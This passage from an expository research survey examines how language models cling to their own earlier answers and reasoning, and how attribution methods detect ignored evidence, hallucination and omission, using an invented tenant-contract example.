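When Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible answer came from another model of similar size, seeing it no longer made a difference (last row of the table). A sensible reader would do the reverse, because another model's answer is some evidence about the city, while the reader's own earlier answer adds nothing to what it already knows. The bias therefore seems to depend on the answer being the model's own rather than on the information it contains.

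Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, report something similar in research agents, which search the web over many steps. After a search, an agent has to decide whether to open one of the pages or try a different query. The researchers collected 245 cases in which the results were clearly irrelevant and 209 in which at least one looked useful, and kept only cases where three annotators agreed. They presented the same results once in a transcript that showed the model itself calling the search tool and once as outside information.

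| Model | Irrelevant results, own search: searches again | Irrelevant results, outside information: searches again | Useful results, own search: opens a page | Useful results, outside information: opens a page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68% | 82% | 95% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 62% | 98% | 96% |
| Qwen3-max | 26% | 41% | 98% | 97% |
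| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 59% | 98% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 25% | 100% | 92% |

When the search results were irrelevant, every model persisted more often if the search was its own. Of the cases where a model was right in one presentation and wrong in the other, 91.9 percent were switches towards persistence. When the results were useful, the same tendency helped, because opening a page was the correct decision.

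Zhang and colleagues describe this as a loss of objectivity, but the models may simply have become readier to open pages. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. Its measure d′ shows how well a judge tells two kinds of case apart, however readily the judge gives either answer:

d′ = z(rate of new searches after irrelevant results) − z(rate of new searches after useful results)

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. If every failure to open a page counts as a new search, Claude's d′ is 2.40 for its own searches and 2.42 for outside information. GPT-4.1's is 1.15 and 1.30, and Gemini's is 1.59 and 2.09. Claude thus told relevant from irrelevant results equally well in both presentations and differed only in how readily it searched again. Gemini may have judged its own searches less well, although few of its errors involved useful results, so its figures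 are uncertain.

Part of the gap also has a simpler possible explanation. When the results are presented as outside information, the transcript contains no search by the model. An agent that hasn't searched yet may start with a search regardless of what it has been shown, which would produce both halves of the pattern. A better comparison would keep the search in the transcript but attribute it to another agent, as Kumaran and colleagues did with answers.

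Zhang and colleagues also tested a filter that is given only the task, the query and the results. With this filter, GPT-4.1 rejected 87 percent of the irrelevant results and still opened a page in 96 percent of the useful cases, so it became better at telling useful results from irrelevant ones. Claude rejected 76 percent of the irrelevant results, more than when it could see its own search but less than with outside information. The filter can also discard a page whose summary looks irrelevant but whose text contains the answer.

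### Removing all the earlier replies

The experiments so far used short, artificial exchanges. Huang and colleagues took 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds and compared the answers four models wrote with the full history to those they wrote with less of it. GPT-5 judged which answer was better. Replacing the assistant's replies with one-sentence summaries gave answers about as good as the full history did in three of the four models, as did keeping only the latest exchange. Replacing every reply with a placeholder gave answers about as good in only one model. Deleting the user's earlier messages as well made the answers clearly worse in all four.

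Part of the reason is that many messages in the middle of a conversation don't depend on what came before. GPT-5 classified 36.4 percent of mid-conversation messages as new, self-contained requests. Another 30.5 percent were follow-ups with concrete feedback, such as asking for the code in Python instead of Java, and 33.1 percent were follow-ups without concrete feedback, such as "Reflect on your response". Deleting the earlier replies may change little on a self-contained request, even if the model would hold on to a mistaken answer when challenged, so an average over all turns is a poor measure of lock-in.

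The researchers also used Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for harm from earlier replies in 150 of the conversations. It flagged 14.3 percent of GPT-5.2's responses for carrying over something they should not have. Most often, the response followed the content or style of an earlier reply when the user had asked for something else. Others reused unsuitable code or repeated a false statement.

To rule out the length of the history as the cause, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated the flagged responses again. None of the 96 they retested showed the problem. This result was almost guaranteed, because the errors were no longer there to carry over. A stronger test would also have regenerated the responses with the original replies in place, to see how many errors disappeared by chance.

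Li and colleagues used divided instructions like those of Laban and colleagues, which have correct answers and so can be scored without a judge's opinion of quality. They replayed 2,973 finished conversations from five models with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged". On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by only 0.027, from 0.550 to 0.577. The shorter text does not explain the gain, since padding the placeholder made almost no difference (0.068 against 0.069 in a subset of 264 conversations).

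The average change is small, but it combines large gains and large losses. Removing the replies raised the score by 0.223 on tasks where the model had to call the right functions. It lowered the score by 0.133 on coding tasks, perhaps because the model needed the code it had already written. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149 on average, while the other four models' scores rose.

The tasks that a model either passes or fails show how gains and losses offset each other.

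| Result with the original replies | Conversations | Result after removing the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 595 | 303 passed (50.9%) |
| Passed | 1,329 | 195 failed (14.7%) |

Removing the replies turned half of the failures into successes and one in seven successes into failures. But successes outnumbered failures by more than two to one, so the net gain was 108 conversations out of 1,924, or 5.6 percentage points.

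### Removing one reply at a time

Li and colleagues tested which replies mattered by replacing them one at a time, a procedure they call Turn Surgery. They kept everything before the chosen reply, replaced the reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model regenerate all its later replies to the same user messages. They did this only for conversations in which the model had done well with the full instructions and worse with the divided ones. They chose 237 of 977 such conversations before seeing any results, so that every model and task was represented.

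In 63.7 percent of the 237 conversations, at least one of these edits raised the final score. These conversations had all gone badly, so their scores had much more room to rise than to fall. The average gain of 0.027 covers all the conversations, including the many successful ones whose scores an edit could only leave unchanged or lower.

The larger figure also counts a conversation if any one of several attempts works. There were about six edits per conversation. If each had an independent 15 percent chance of helping, at least one would help in

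1 − 0.85⁶ = 62 percent

of conversations. In fact, the average edit had a 31.5 percent chance of helping, a 57.6 percent chance of changing nothing and a 10.8 percent chance of doing harm. Independent edits with those odds would have helped in about 90 percent of conversations, so the helpful edits must have clustered in some conversations and been absent from others.

Some of the improvement would have happened without any edit. Models can write different answers on different runs, even when the program always picks the most probable token, as it did here, so a set of failures will tend to improve when the model tries again. Li and colleagues reran 60 of the edits with the largest effects, and only 43 gave the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) in all three runs.

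The control for 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations was a replay in which the model regenerated the later replies but the chosen reply was left unedited. Editing one reply raised the score by an average of 0.085 over this control. Of 219 edits, 57 scored higher than the unedited replay, 35 scored lower and 127 made no difference. Replacing all the earlier replies in the same 40 conversations raised the score by 0.358 compared with regenerating the final answer with the history unchanged.

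Earlier replies can therefore do a lot of harm in conversations that go wrong, even after allowing for chance. It is less certain how often a single edit would fix such a conversation, because the 63.7 percent includes improvements that might also have occurred in a replay without the edit.

Li and colleagues found no simple rule an overseer could use to choose which reply to remove without trying them all. A reply's distance from the final question had almost no correlation (−0.005) with the effect of removing it. In Qwen3-14B, the amount of attention a reply received did not distinguish replies whose removal helped from those whose removal changed nothing, so a high attention share on the first reply in the tenant's conversation would be a poor reason to delete it.

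### When dependence is lock-in

A model should often depend on its earlier replies. If the tenant asks it to shorten the letter it just drafted, it needs to work from that letter. If the model has named the variables in a program, it should keep using those names. Consistency has some value even in matters of opinion, since a user who gets a new recommendation every time she asks can't act on any of them. In all these cases, the removal effect of the earlier reply will be large.

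It is also hard to predict when a model needs its earlier replies. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on the text of the conversation, its length and the type of request to predict when the judge would prefer the answer written with the full replies. Its F1 was only about 0.61, where 1 is perfect.

A test for lock-in therefore has to include new information that should change the answer. Suppose a contract says 60 days, the model correctly answers "60 days", and the tenant then pastes a signed amendment that raises the period to 90. An analyst can run the conversation with and without the amendment and vary how the first reply appears. The table gives invented rates at which the model answers "90 days".

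| How the first reply appears | Without the amendment | With the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| As the model's own | 1% | 55% |
| Replaced by a placeholder | 1% | 95% |
| As another assistant's | 1% | 92% |

Removing the model's first reply changes nothing when there is no amendment, so an ordinary removal test would not reveal a problem. When there is an amendment, that reply lowers the rate of correct answers by 40 percentage points. Most of this drop disappears when the same words are attributed to another assistant, so it occurs mainly because the model treats the reply as its own.

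If the last figure were 56 percent instead of 92, the cause would be something in the reply itself. The reply might contain an error that would mislead any reader, or it might give a good reason, such as a quoted clause under which amendments take effect only after a year. The analyst would have to read the reply and judge whether its reason holds.

She would also need to vary the strength of the new evidence, as Kumaran and colleagues did with the adviser's accuracy. A model that switches to 90 days for a signed amendment should usually stay at 60 for a rumour that the landlord is planning one. If it switches in both cases, it gives weak evidence too much weight, and hiding its first reply could make that fault worse.

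Three controls matter for any such test. The analyst has to repeat the unedited conversation to measure how much the answer varies by chance. She should also compare the placeholder with deletion, since the two had opposite effects on one of Suresh and colleagues' models. She also has to use the system prompt the model will have in practice, since changing that prompt alone reversed the direction of most couplings in one of Armstrong's models.

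## Reasoning that settles on an answer early

A model can also commit to an answer while reasoning, before it replies. Reasoning traces often reach an answer and then spend many sentences checking or restating it. If the tenant's model concludes "60 days" halfway through its reasoning, the second half may be a check that could still change the answer, or it may have no effect. If it has no effect, the model may be unable to change its answer, or it may have already finished the problem.

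### Finding the jump

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located the point where the answer settles. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Let the model write a complete reasoning trace and split it into sentences.
2. Cut the trace after each sentence in turn, and also make a version with no reasoning at all.
3. End the reasoning there and add words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", so that the model has to answer at once.
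4. Record the answer and the model's confidence, measured as the probability of the answer's first token.
5. Find the sentence with the largest jump in confidence.

If pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i, the jump at that sentence is pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest jump the commitment boundary. In this invented trace, the commitment boundary is sentence 3.

| Last sentence before the cut | Confidence in "60 days" | Jump |
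|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.20 | – |
| 1. "She wants to know how much notice to give." | 0.22 | +0.02 |
| 2. "The 30 days in the payment clause are for rent." | 0.30 | +0.08 |
| 3. "The notice clause gives 60 days." | 0.95 | +0.65 |
| 4. "Wait, a schedule might change that." | 0.91 | −0.04 |
| 5. "There is no such schedule." | 0.95 | +0.04 |
| 6. "So the notice period is 60 days." | 0.97 | +0.02 |

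In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, confidence tended to rise in one step rather than gradually. The largest jump in a trace was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The comparison matters because every trace has a largest jump, even when confidence rises gradually.

The researchers tested three open models on mathematics, logic and science problems. Gemma-4-26B often reached the boundary after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent.

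These figures cover only traces in which reasoning helped. Scalena and colleagues dropped a trace if the model was already right without reasoning, or if reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. They also dropped traces in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one, as 420 and 49 did in one case. Every remaining trace therefore contains a substantial rise in confidence, which makes a clear boundary easier to find, and nearly all of them went from a wrong answer to a right one.

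### Errors before and after the jump

To check that the text before the boundary matters more, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, raising or lowering each by 1 to 5. When they changed 20 percent of the numbers up to the boundary, the model still gave its original answer in 61 percent of runs, compared with 95 percent when they changed 20 percent of the numbers after it. When they changed half the numbers, the model kept its answer in 27 percent of runs for changes up to the boundary and 72 percent for changes after it.

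Part of this gap comes from the design. For changes before the boundary, the researchers cut off the rest of the trace, so the model had no later text from which to recover the right numbers. For changes after it, the uncorrupted first part stayed in place. The 72 percent is also lower than one would expect if the later text had no influence. Deleting that text never changed the answer, but corrupting half its numbers did in more than a quarter of runs, so text that the model doesn't need for the right answer can still lead it to a wrong one.

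Cutting a trace at every sentence takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained a probe to recognise from the hidden states whether the model had no answer yet, a passing guess or its final answer. The probe signals a boundary after two "final answer" predictions in a row. The table gives its results on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| Model | Detected | Signalled too early | Never signalled | Exactly at the boundary | Reasoning saved by stopping there |
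|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 92% | 6% | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 2% | 0% | 4% | 48% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62% | 16% | 25% | 15% | 55% |

The detection rates are less impressive than they look. Scalena and colleagues define a detection as a signal within two sentences of the boundary. But detections, early signals and misses add up to roughly 100 percent for each model, so the detection count seems to include signals that came much later. If so, a probe that always signaled only at the last sentence would score 100 percent. The median delay ranged from 9 percent of the trace for gpt-oss-20b to 30 percent for Gemma.

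The probe can still save computation. Stopping gpt-oss-20b at the probe's first "final answer" prediction cut 39 percent of the reasoning and kept 89 percent of the accuracy. Waiting for five such predictions in a row cut 26 percent and kept 98 percent.

### Other definitions, other boundaries

Other researchers have used the same kind of cut with different definitions of settling. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as settled at the first cut where the model gets it right. The study covered 1,880 correct traces from four reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, at least half the traces needed only their opening step. But the earliest cut came after that step, so a question that the model could answer without reasoning would also count as settled at the opening step.

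*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed at a cut only if its answer is right there and at every later cut. By this definition, commitment came near the end of the trace. A model could often give the right answer at the start, lose it during the reasoning and recover it later. The tasks and models also differed between these studies, so the definition may not explain the whole contrast. Still, a statement that a model "settled at 20 percent" means little without a definition of settling.

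How early a model settles on an answer also depends on the question's difficulty. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used forced answers and probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final choice from partial traces. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, both methods were accurate from the start of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both started near chance and improved gradually. Scalena and colleagues found that the boundary depended more on the model than on difficulty, but their filter had removed questions the model could answer without reasoning, and it probably settles on those answers earliest.

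### When settling becomes lock-in

An early boundary is to be expected when a model has solved the problem. In the invented trace, the model finds the right clause in sentence 3, and nothing in the contract gives it a reason to change its answer afterwards. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) examined 379 points in mathematical reasoning where a small model already had the correct answer, and generated four new continuations from each. At 348 of them, all four continuations kept the correct answer.

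A model that settles on an answer early is locked in only if the answer doesn't change in response to contrary evidence or an error the model could find. The commitment boundary marks only when confidence rose, whether the answer was right or wrong, while Duszenko's sycophantic anchors mark a fall in accuracy. Scalena and colleagues kept traces that reasoning had improved, so their sample is poorly suited to finding mistakes that reasoning failed to correct.

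*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) reports that in 33.8 percent of the wrong multiple-choice answers Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave after reasoning about an image, the wrong option already ranked highest by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed there until the end. The image remained in the input throughout, but the model may have been unable to interpret it, in which case reconsidering more readily would not have helped.

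### Wrong answers that survive full reasoning

Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, measured how often reasoning leaves an initial mistake in place. They asked a model to answer directly, then had it reason fully about the same question. The last column shows how many of the initially wrong answers were unchanged after reasoning.

| Model and question set | Initially wrong | Same wrong answer after reasoning |
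|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 52% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B, MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 42% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B, DetectBench (finding clues in a text) | 44% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, MMLU-Pro | 41% | 32% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, MuSR | 38% | 59% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, DetectBench | 39% | 35% |

Some of these repeats would occur by chance. If a question has only two options, a model that is wrong twice must give the same wrong answer both times. Some MuSR questions have two options, while MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten, which may account for part of the difference between the two benchmarks.

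The direct answer and the reasoning came from separate runs, so the direct answer could not have influenced the reasoning. The model probably made the same mistake twice because both runs used the same weights. Shen and Yao's other results support this explanation, because when most of 20 independent samples were wrong, the wrong ones tended to agree with each other.

Shen and Yao also asked Qwen3-8B to choose between an answer taken partway through its reasoning and its final answer when the two differed. It chose the final answer more than 95 percent of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, the model picked it in 6.7 percent of cases on MMLU-Pro and never on MuSR. This is the opposite of sticking with an early answer, though the model may just have solved the question again and reached the same final answer.

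### The Martingale Score

Researchers can test whether reasoning tends to strengthen whatever a model already believes, even without an answer key. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) bases such a test on a property of Bayesian reasoning. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.7 can't rationally expect to give it 0.8 after thinking it over, because if she expected that, she should already give it 0.8. Her belief may change a lot, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the change from her starting belief.

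He and colleagues take many questions and fit a straight line:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. With Δ for the change and b for the starting belief, it is

M = Σ (Δ − average Δ)(b − average b) / Σ (b − average b)²

When M is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise more than beliefs that start low, a pattern He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. When M is negative, beliefs tend to move back the other way. The table shows three invented reasoners on four questions.

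| Starting belief | Entrenched reasoner ends at | Unpredictable reasoner ends at | Overreacting reasoner ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| **M** | **+0.2** | **0** | **−0.2** |

For the entrenched reasoner, the changes are −0.06, −0.02, +0.02 and +0.06. The formula's numerator is 0.04 and its denominator is 0.20, so M is 0.2. The unpredictable reasoner changes its beliefs more on average, but its starting beliefs don't predict the direction of the changes.

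He et al. tested six models on forecasting questions, debates from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read each step of the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and system prompt. The average per step was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for the forum debates. The reported average for papers is 0.086, but that matches the average of the scores' absolute values. The signed average is about 0.057. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall, with an average of 0.072 compared with 0.075 without a prompt. On forecasting questions, predictions tended to be less accurate when scores were further from zero.

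The score is seriously limited as a test for lock-in because a model that never changes any belief has an M of exactly 0, the same as an ideal reasoner. The score can therefore detect reasoning that strengthens an early leaning, but not reasoning that settles on an answer immediately and keeps it. It also needs many questions, so it can't identify lock-in in a single trace. Because GPT-4o rated only what the text expressed, a model that starts with cautious wording and ends with firm wording would get a positive score even if its underlying confidence never changed.

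Errors in reading the beliefs matter as well. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, point out that they bias the slope downwards. If the judge rates a starting belief too high, the measured change comes out too low by the same amount. For a perfectly rational reasoner, independent errors of this kind would give an expected slope of

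−(variance of the errors) / (variance of the true starting beliefs + variance of the errors)

With standard deviations of 0.1 for the errors and 0.2 for the beliefs, that is −0.01/0.05, or −0.2, so the reasoner would seem to overreact. After correcting for this bias, Akke and colleagues found that five frontier models choosing biology and chemistry experiments did overreact to new results. The bias can't explain He and colleagues' positive scores, since it lowers scores. A more likely reason for the difference is that Akke and colleagues' models received new data at each step, while He and colleagues studied how models respond to their own reasoning.

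### Changing the evidence under a finished trace

Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, tested the condition for lock-in more directly. They edited the passages that supported an answer so that a different answer became correct, for example by changing a comedian's birthplace. After a model had reasoned from one version of the passages, they swapped in the other, left the reasoning unchanged and asked for a short answer.

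When the models answered straight after their own reasoning, they repeated its outdated conclusion in 66 to 87 percent of these conflicts. They followed the current evidence much more often when a new user message contained the same reasoning followed by the evidence. On one set of questions, gpt-oss-20b's rate rose from 24 to 78 percent. In two of the three models tested both ways, most of the improvement came from putting the evidence last. Labelling the reasoning as the model's own didn't make models rely on it more, unlike the visible first answers in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments.

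Telling Qwen3-14B to check the reasoning against the evidence did not help when it had to answer immediately. It still followed the outdated reasoning in 74 percent of conflicts, compared with 72 percent without the instruction. When it could reason again, with the old trace presented as notes that might be wrong, it followed the evidence in 87 percent of conflicts.

*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics and programming problems, interrupting them partway through with an update that changed the correct answer. The models could then keep reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 60 percent when the update came late. When it came 30 percent of the way through, about 80 percent of the resulting errors came from models that doubted the update and continued with the original problem, although gpt-oss models rarely did this.

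Some of that doubt is understandable, because the update appeared inside the model's own reasoning, where users don't normally write. The system prompt had warned the models to expect updates, but they did better when the update came as a new user message. Adding a sentence in the model's voice saying it had verified the update removed the problem on the two easier mathematics datasets. A model can therefore fail to respond to new evidence because it distrusts the source, as well as because it has already settled on an answer.

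### What attribution would show

In the tenant's trace, sentence 6 only restates the answer, and cutting everything after sentence 3 leaves that answer unchanged. Sentence 6 could still get a high share because it is close to the final answer and contains the same figure. The checks in sentences 4 and 5 could also draw a lot of attention, as self-checking sentences did in the heads that Bogdan and colleagues examined. Scalena and colleagues found that sentences beginning with words such as "wait" and "but" were common after the boundary, and about as frequent as before it.

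Altering a restatement can have a much larger effect than deleting it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave Qwen2.5-3B worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The model answered correctly 40 percent of the time when the steps were correct but the final line was wrong, and 95 percent of the time when the steps were wrong but the final line was correct. Corrupting the last third of a solution reduced accuracy by 76 points when that third included the line stating the answer, but by only 4 points after Garcia removed that line. The effect nearly disappeared in a 32-billion-parameter model, which followed a wrong final line in 1 percent of cases. Tests that corrupt reasoning, including the test on either side of the commitment boundary, may therefore partly measure where the answer is written.

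For the tenant's trace, the methods would probably give the following results.

| Method | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Attention share | High for the model's own text, much of it on sentences 4 to 6 |
| Single-pass attribution | Most credit to the sentences that contain "60", so a low context share |
| Tracing back through the reasoning | Credit moves from sentence 6 to sentence 3 and then to the notice clause |
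| Leave-one-out | Close to zero for sentence 6, and for sentence 3 as well, because each states the answer |
| Truncation | Sentences 4 to 6 are unnecessary |
| Resampling sentence 6 | Close to zero, because nearly every continuation still says 60 |
| Changing "60" to "30" in sentence 6 | A large effect in a small model and perhaps none in a large one |
| Changing the notice clause to 90 days and keeping the trace | The answer stays at 60 if the trace overrides the clause |

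Only changing the notice clause tests for lock-in, and the removal tests can't replace it. When the reasoning and the evidence agreed, removing the reasoning lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 4.7 points in both of Li, Shi and Li's arrangements, so by that measure the model depended equally on its reasoning in both. But when the reasoning and the evidence conflicted, the model followed the evidence more than three times as often in one arrangement as in the other.

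## Evidence that the answer ignores

A model can overlook evidence even when it has given no earlier answer. Suppose the tenant asks in a new chat and the model's first reply is "30 days", although the contract says 60. The notice clause is then ignored evidence, meaning text in the context that should affect the answer but doesn't. Ignored evidence usually has a removal effect near zero and lowers the context share, but evidence that the model used properly can score just as low.

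### Four explanations for a low score

If the notice clause scores close to zero, the model may have ignored it, but there are three other possible explanations. The clause may be redundant because a covering letter also gives the period as 60 days, and either text would have been enough. The model may have copied the figure into its reasoning and answered from that copy, which can cause what Tang and colleagues call provenance collapse. Or it may have weighed the clause and rejected it, for instance because a signed amendment cuts the period to 30 days.

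An analyst can tell these cases apart by changing the clause to 90 days and then making three more changes, each added to the ones before. The table gives invented figures for how often the model answers "90 days".

| Explanation | Clause changed, old reasoning kept | Reasoning written afresh | Other copies of the figure changed | Contrary evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used through a note | 3% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
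| Redundant | 3% | 40% | 95% | 95% |
| Weighed and rejected | 1% | 1% | 2% | 94% |
| Never used | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If the answer begins to follow the clause reliably only after the amendment is removed, the model had read the clause, but the amendment overrode it. The analyst still has to judge whether the amendment was a good reason to override the clause.

Deleting the clause is a weaker test than changing its figure, because a model that answers 60 days by default would still give that answer. Changing the figure introduces a conflict between the contract and the model's default answer, and this conflict can itself affect the result. A model that uses a 60-day period from a contract might ignore a 900-day period and give its default answer instead. The new figure should therefore be plausible, and the analyst should try more than one.

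### Translations detached from their source

Nearly everything in a translation should come from the source sentence, so a low source share is more suspicious in translation than a low context share is in a chat. Early translation tests used artificial errors. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, inserted an unknown-word token into the partial translation, which made the system ignore the source.

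Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tested the source share on errors that a system had made unprompted. They used 3,415 German-to-English translations that other researchers had picked from 1.8 million because at least one of ten methods flagged them as suspicious. Professional annotators had judged 323 of them to be hallucinations, meaning severe errors detached from the source. In the worst kind, called fully detached, the source supports none of the content. Dale and colleagues computed the source share of each output token with ALTI+ and averaged it over the translation.

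The table compares this average with the length-adjusted log-probability the system gave its own translation, and with LaBSE, a separate model that compares the meanings of sentences in different languages. The precision figures use a threshold that catches 90 percent of the hallucinations.

| Signal | AUROC, all hallucinations | AUROC, fully detached | Precision, all hallucinations | Precision, fully detached |
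|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source share | 0.849 | 0.987 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| Log-probability | 0.830 | 0.935 | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 0.985 | 25.9% | 70.3% |

The source share was more than twice as precise as the log-probability at detecting fully detached translations, and nearly matched LaBSE. It was much less useful for hallucinations in general. Its precision there was 12.5 percent, only slightly better than the 9.5 percent that flagging every translation would have given, and reaching it meant flagging about two-thirds of the set. Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging is part of the reason, since a translation with one invented clause can still have a high average source share. One invented date in a long letter to the tenant's landlord would be hard to detect for the same reason.

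The results also depended on the language pair. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) had professional translators annotate one multilingual system's translations in 18 directions. For comparison, they also made the system produce artificial errors by scaling down the output of the attention layers that attend to the source. The scores below are similar to AUROC but also reward ranking severe errors above mild ones.

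| Signal | Natural hallucinations | Artificial hallucinations | Natural omissions | Artificial omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Source share | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Average use of each source token | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The source share detected artificial hallucinations better than the log-probability did, but it was worse at detecting natural ones. This is unsurprising, because the researchers created the artificial errors by weakening the connection that the source share measures. A method based on unusual attention patterns scored only 0.53 on natural hallucinations. Artificial errors can still help develop a detector. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) learned the typical pattern of contributions from errors they had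 induced by altering the source. Their detector found natural hallucinations in two language pairs better than several strong classifiers did.

When a general language model translates, its prompt can include example translations as well as the source sentence. Zaranis and colleagues used a low source share to detect fully detached translations, as labeled by another language model. The AUROC was 0.97 and 0.89 for Tower in two language directions, but 0.52 for Llama-2. Most of Tower's hallucinations reproduced an example from the prompt, like the copied translation described earlier, while Llama-2's usually did not. A low share for one document is therefore most useful as a warning when the model's errors come from copying something else.

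### What the answer leaves out

Attribution starts from the words a model wrote, so omissions are especially hard for it to detect. Suppose the contract requires notice in writing, and the model tells the tenant only that the notice period is 60 days. Every word of that answer may rest on the contract, which would make the context share high, and the answer contains no token about writing whose score could reveal the omission. In the table above, the source share detected natural omissions no better than chance.

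*HalOmi* therefore reverses the calculation and measures how much each source token contributed to the translation. In one example, the Spanish translation correctly renders the first of two sentences about the discovery of a tomb but omits the second. Its log-probability is higher than that of a complete translation in the same set of examples, and its source share is an ordinary 0.56, but the average contribution of each source token is only 0.29.

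Length explains much of that drop. Both measures add up the same contributions and differ only in what they divide by:

source share = sum of all contributions / number of output tokens

average use = sum of all contributions / number of source tokens

so that

average use = source share × output tokens / source tokens

If a translation is half as long as its source, the average use is half the source share, whichever words are missing. The 0.77 for natural omissions may therefore be largely due to short translations, and the comparison did not include the length ratio alone. Scores for individual source words are better evidence of what the system left out. Dale and colleagues also tested these and found that contributions identified omitted words better than log-probability did, and that combining the two worked better still. *OTTAWA* (2024) checks for omissions by aligning the words of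 the source with those of the translation.

Omissions are also harder to identify in an answer about a contract than in a translation, which should carry over the whole source. Most of the contract, including the rules on parking, will have no influence on a good answer to the tenant's question. A checker therefore has to judge what the tenant needs to know before counting an unused clause as an omission.

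An analyst who has decided that the answer should have mentioned written notice can add "You must give notice in writing" to the end of the answer and compute the sentence's log-probability with and without the clause in the context. If the clause makes the sentence much more probable, the model can use the clause but didn't mention it, and asking for all the conditions may be enough to fix the answer. If the clause makes no difference, the model may have missed it, or may already expect such a rule from training. To help tell these apart, the analyst can change the clause to require notice by courier, change the sentence to match, and repeat the test.

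### Reading the document and answering from memory

Detectors such as Lookback Lens measure whether a model attends to the context, but a model can attend to the right clause and still answer from its parametric knowledge. This problem matters most in retrieval-augmented generation, where a program fetches documents for the model to use. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studied cases in which the fetched documents were accurate and relevant but the answer contradicted them or went beyond them. It scores the context and the model's parametric knowledge separately, so both scores can be high or both low.

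The context score starts from an attention head. For each token the model writes, the method finds the tenth of the document's tokens that receive the most attention from that head. It averages their hidden states in the last layer and computes

context score = cosine similarity between that average and the new token's hidden state

A head that attends to the notice clause gets a low score if the model then writes something unrelated to it.

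The memory score comes from the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network between the attention layers, which are thought to store much of what a model learned in training. A technique called the logit lens converts a hidden state partway through the network into probabilities for the next word. ReDeEP does this just before and just after a feed-forward layer and measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. A large difference counts as a large addition from memory. A regression then combines the scores from selected layers and heads:

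hallucination score = α × (sum of memory scores) − β × (sum of context scores)

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores on truthful answers than on hallucinated ones, and the later feed-forward layers added more in hallucinated answers. Sun and colleagues concluded that the model more often lost information its heads had attended to than failed to attend to it. That would explain why a detector that measures only attention can miss such errors. Across three Llama models, ReDeEP's AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.73 to 0.82, only about 0.02 to 0.04 above SAPLMA, a plain classifier trained on hidden states. The gap was much larger on a second dataset.

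The two scores measure less than their names suggest. If the model remembers "60 days" and also attends to the "60 days" in the contract, the two hidden states will probably be similar, and the context score will be high whether the answer came from memory or from the contract. The feed-forward layers also process information that attention has brought in from the document, so a change there need not come from memory. *FACTUM* (2026) argues that the logit lens is an unreliable guide to what a hidden state contains. It also objects that the context score includes the whole prompt, although ReDeEP's published formula covers only the retrieved text.

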